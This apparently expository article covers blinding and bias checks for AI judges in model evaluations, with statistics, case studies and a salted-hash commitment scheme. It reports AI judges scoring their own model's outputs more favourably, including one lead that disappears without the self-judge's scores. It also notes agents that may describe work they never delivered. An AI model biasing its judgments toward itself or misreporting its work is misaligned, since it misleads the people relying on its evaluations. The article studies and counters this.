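The second judge labels 60% of the programs as its own regardless of who wrote them, so it can't tell them apart. Adding the two indices shows the difference between the judges, with a total of 0.80 for the first and 0 for the second.

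The question should offer only two authors. A judge that guessed at random among all five agents would be right 20% of the time and wrong 80%, giving an index of −0.60.

Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate the index for a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a human sonographer had made the initial assessment of each heart scan. The cardiologists often didn't know, and their right guesses only slightly outnumbered their wrong ones. The indices were 0.07 for the AI's assessments and 0.09 for the sonographers', so the blinding worked well.

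### Why a correct guess need not mean a biased score

An evaluator may know who produced something without that affecting the result. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device*, a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, gave households either a working filter or a placebo. Of the 99 households with a working filter, 97 correctly guessed that it worked, a blinding index of 0.96. Most households with the placebo also believed that their filter worked. The researchers found no evidence that households' guesses were associated with how much diarrhoea they reported.

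An AI judge's guess about which programs its own model wrote may also depend on the scores it gives. A judge that associates its own model with good code may claim whichever programs it thinks are correct. If its model does write the best code, many of these guesses will be right even if the judge didn't recognise the model's style. To distinguish this from bias, the team can compare the judge's scores for claimed and unclaimed programs that fail the same hidden tests. A difference suggests bias, although the faults in the claimed programs may be harder to spot.

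An index near zero doesn't rule out bias, since familiar wording or a shared mistake can sway a judge that hasn't recognised the author. The team therefore also needs to measure bias in the scores directly.

### Comparing masked and labelled grading

To measure how an agent's name affects the verdicts, the team can submit each program three times in separate contexts, twice with the same masked prompt and once with the agent's name added to it. If adding the name changes 12% of the accept-or-reject verdicts and repeating the masked prompt changes 5%, the difference of 7 percentage points is what Lukassen and colleagues call the excess.

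Without this subtraction, a judge that often changes its verdict would look biased, and a very consistent judge would look better than it is. The typical typed decision model appeared more robust than the typical 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when measured by the share of unchanged verdicts alone, but in only three when measured by the excess.

The excess can understate the cue's effect but not overstate it, provided chance affects labelled and repeated prompts equally. Lukassen and colleagues give the example of a judge that changes 10% of verdicts by chance and sees a cue that would change 20%. If the two are independent, both act on 2% of items, and because there are only two possible verdicts, the second change reverses the first. The observed share of changed verdicts is then 18% + 8% = 26%, an excess of 16 points instead of 20. Dividing the excess by 1 − 2*r*, where *r*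 is the share that changes on repetition, corrects for this and gives 7/0.9, or 7.8 points, in the running example. Lukassen and colleagues don't use the correction because chance and the cue are unlikely to be independent, since both probably affect close calls most.

The team also needs to test enough programs. With the percentages above, the 95% interval for the excess would run from about 2 to 12 points with 200 programs, and from about 4.6 to 9.4 with all 1,000. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole interval lies above 5 points, so even testing all 1,000 programs would not quite be enough to call this judge biased.

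The test also needs a neutral control sentence. Lukassen and colleagues added notes that gave one of the assistants an identity such as "refugee", and a neutral note that called it a "software engineer". For the typical typed decision model, the excess was 3 points with the identity notes and 4 points with the neutral note, so a researcher who tested only the identity notes could have mistaken their effect for prejudice.

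The excess doesn't show which agents benefit. To find out, the team should compare how each agent's acceptance rate changes when the authors are named. If naming them raises acceptance by 6 points for the judge's own agent and lowers it by 1 point for the others, the names have shifted the comparison by 7 points in favour of the judge's own agent.

### Bias that remains after masking

Comparing masked and labelled prompts can't detect a bias that is present in both. Brueckner and colleagues looked for this kind of bias by comparing each competing judge with the rest of the panel. They calculated how much higher a judge scored its own runs than the other competitors' runs, then subtracted the same difference in the other two judges' scores. This adjusts for the judge's strictness and for the quality of its runs as scored by the other two judges.

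The result was 0.11 points on a ten-point scale for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither judge saw any names. The published averages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol scored other models' runs about a point lower than the other judges did. It scored its own runs only about 0.2 points lower. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, compared with 8.15 and 8.29 from the other judges.

This changed the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came first overall by 0.42 points, but both other judges put Claude Opus 5 first. Brueckner and colleagues therefore treat the top of the ranking as unresolved. They can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol recognised its own style, repeated its own mistakes when judging, or found real faults that the other judges missed. No human scored any of the runs, so there is no outside standard for deciding between these explanations.

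### Auditing the judge's instructions

A judge's prompt can contain an unintended hint that biases the judge. Zhang and colleagues found one in their own study of whether models see intentions in short animations of moving triangles. Three AI judges rated each model's description of a clip from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The prompt included an expected score, such as "4–5", based on the average for typical adults in an earlier study. The human raters in that study knew what each clip was meant to show, but nobody had told them what score to expect.

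The hint made the comparison partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues were comparing the models with those same human averages. They deleted the hint and had the same judges score the same descriptions again. The average score for clips designed to suggest mental states fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and from 2.33 to 2.25 in a version with differently formatted images. Typical adults had averaged 4.3, so the models still scored far below them. A shift of 0.15 points could matter more in a close ranking of the models.

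Zhang and colleagues also excluded the 60 of 324 scores where the judge and the model came from the same family, and the median scores did not change. This is weak evidence against family bias, because the median of whole-number scores can stay the same while the average changes.

In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven judges grade three models' answers to 58 questions, once with the answering model's name hidden and once with it shown. No judge graded its own answers, so the study concerns reputation more than self-preference. The largest reported effect was on questions about the dispute over computer chips, where GLM 5.1 gave Sarvam M's answers 7 points more when it was told which model wrote them (*p* = 0.025).

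The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests. The two main analyses, on factual and subjective questions, contain 36 tests with no correction for multiple comparisons. Three have a *p*-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. The smallest *p*-value is 0.0042, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014. Some comparisons use as few as six questions. The formula for the gap also contradicts the text. It subtracts the named score from the anonymous one, but in the text a positive gap means that naming the author raised the score.

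### Committing scores before the names are revealed

Pardasani and Singh also address the problem that outsiders can't check whether a company really graded its models blind, which better statistics wouldn't solve. In their system, the judge's software combines the score with a secret random string, called a salt, and publishes a hash of the two on a blockchain. The system then reveals the author's name, and finally the software discloses the score and the salt so that anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the score hasn't changed. Without the salt, an outsider could find the score early by hashing every possible score and looking for a match.

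The hash proves when the score was fixed, but not what the judge saw beforehand. A dishonest company could put the name in the prompt, or grade an answer ten times and commit only the score it liked. To make this harder, the company could also commit the prompts, the list of items and the number of planned runs before grading starts. An independent organisation could store the hashes with a time stamp, so a blockchain may not be needed.

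### What "blinded judge" means in recent papers

Recent papers use "blinded" for quite different arrangements. In *Diffs vs. Whole Files*, Andrejev (2026) compares two ways of training models to edit code and describes the judge as "fully blinded". Andrejev gave the judge the instruction, the original file and one edited file, but withheld which model had written the edit, how that model had been trained and whether the code had passed an automatic check. Hiding the check's result made sense because Andrejev wanted a second opinion on quality, but a judge that has to decide whether code works would normally need that result.

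In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Khan, 2026), five models ranked one another's anonymous answers. Khan removed identifying marks where possible, randomised the order for each judge and stored the key matching answers to models separately. But each model also ranked its own answer, so any self-preference that remained after masking would have affected the results.

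*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) hid which system had proposed each research problem until scoring was finished. It put all proposals into a common format and marked any field that a system hadn't filled in as "not provided". Because the systems filled in different fields, a judge could have used the gaps to tell them apart. Leaving out fields that only some systems produce would remove this clue, but also content that the rubric rewards.

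Human checks of an AI judge need blinding too. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), three physicians saw only a medical case and a response, not the model, the experimental condition or the labels from two AI judges. If they had seen those labels, they might have followed them, which would have made the AI judges look more accurate.

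"Blind" can also mean that the judge lacks evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a "blind" judge assesses an answer without the source text. Giving the text to three judges raised their F1 scores from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their study "double-blind" because their judges knew what each clip was meant to show. Instead, they list what each side could and couldn't see.

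### Costs and cases where masking fails

Brueckner and colleagues spent $997 on 4,806 assessments, or about 21 cents each, and $3,649 on the runs themselves. Grading everything three times, as the comparison of masked and labelled prompts requires, would have cost about $2,000 more, while doing this for a random tenth of the runs would have cost about $200. Simple comparisons are much cheaper. Lukassen and colleagues paid $2.59 per 1,000 judgments with GPT-6.1 Sol and $7.28 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

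Losing evidence can be a bigger drawback of stricter masking than the expense. Files and logs contain many clues to an agent's identity, so one way to hide it would be to show the judge only the agent's final message. But in *K-Bench*, 48% of runs left no output file, and judges that opened the folders could see this. A judge that read only the messages might have rewarded an agent for describing work it hadn't delivered.

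Masking is impossible when the identifying feature is part of what the judge has to assess. For example, only one agent may produce a certain kind of file, or the task may require an answer in the agent's usual style. A judge may also identify a well-known program from its training data.

In these cases, the team should use judges from other model families for the ranking and have people check a sample of their verdicts. If the team has to include the competing judge, it can publish the ranking with and without that judge's scores. A lead that disappears without those scores, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, is too uncertain to report as a win.
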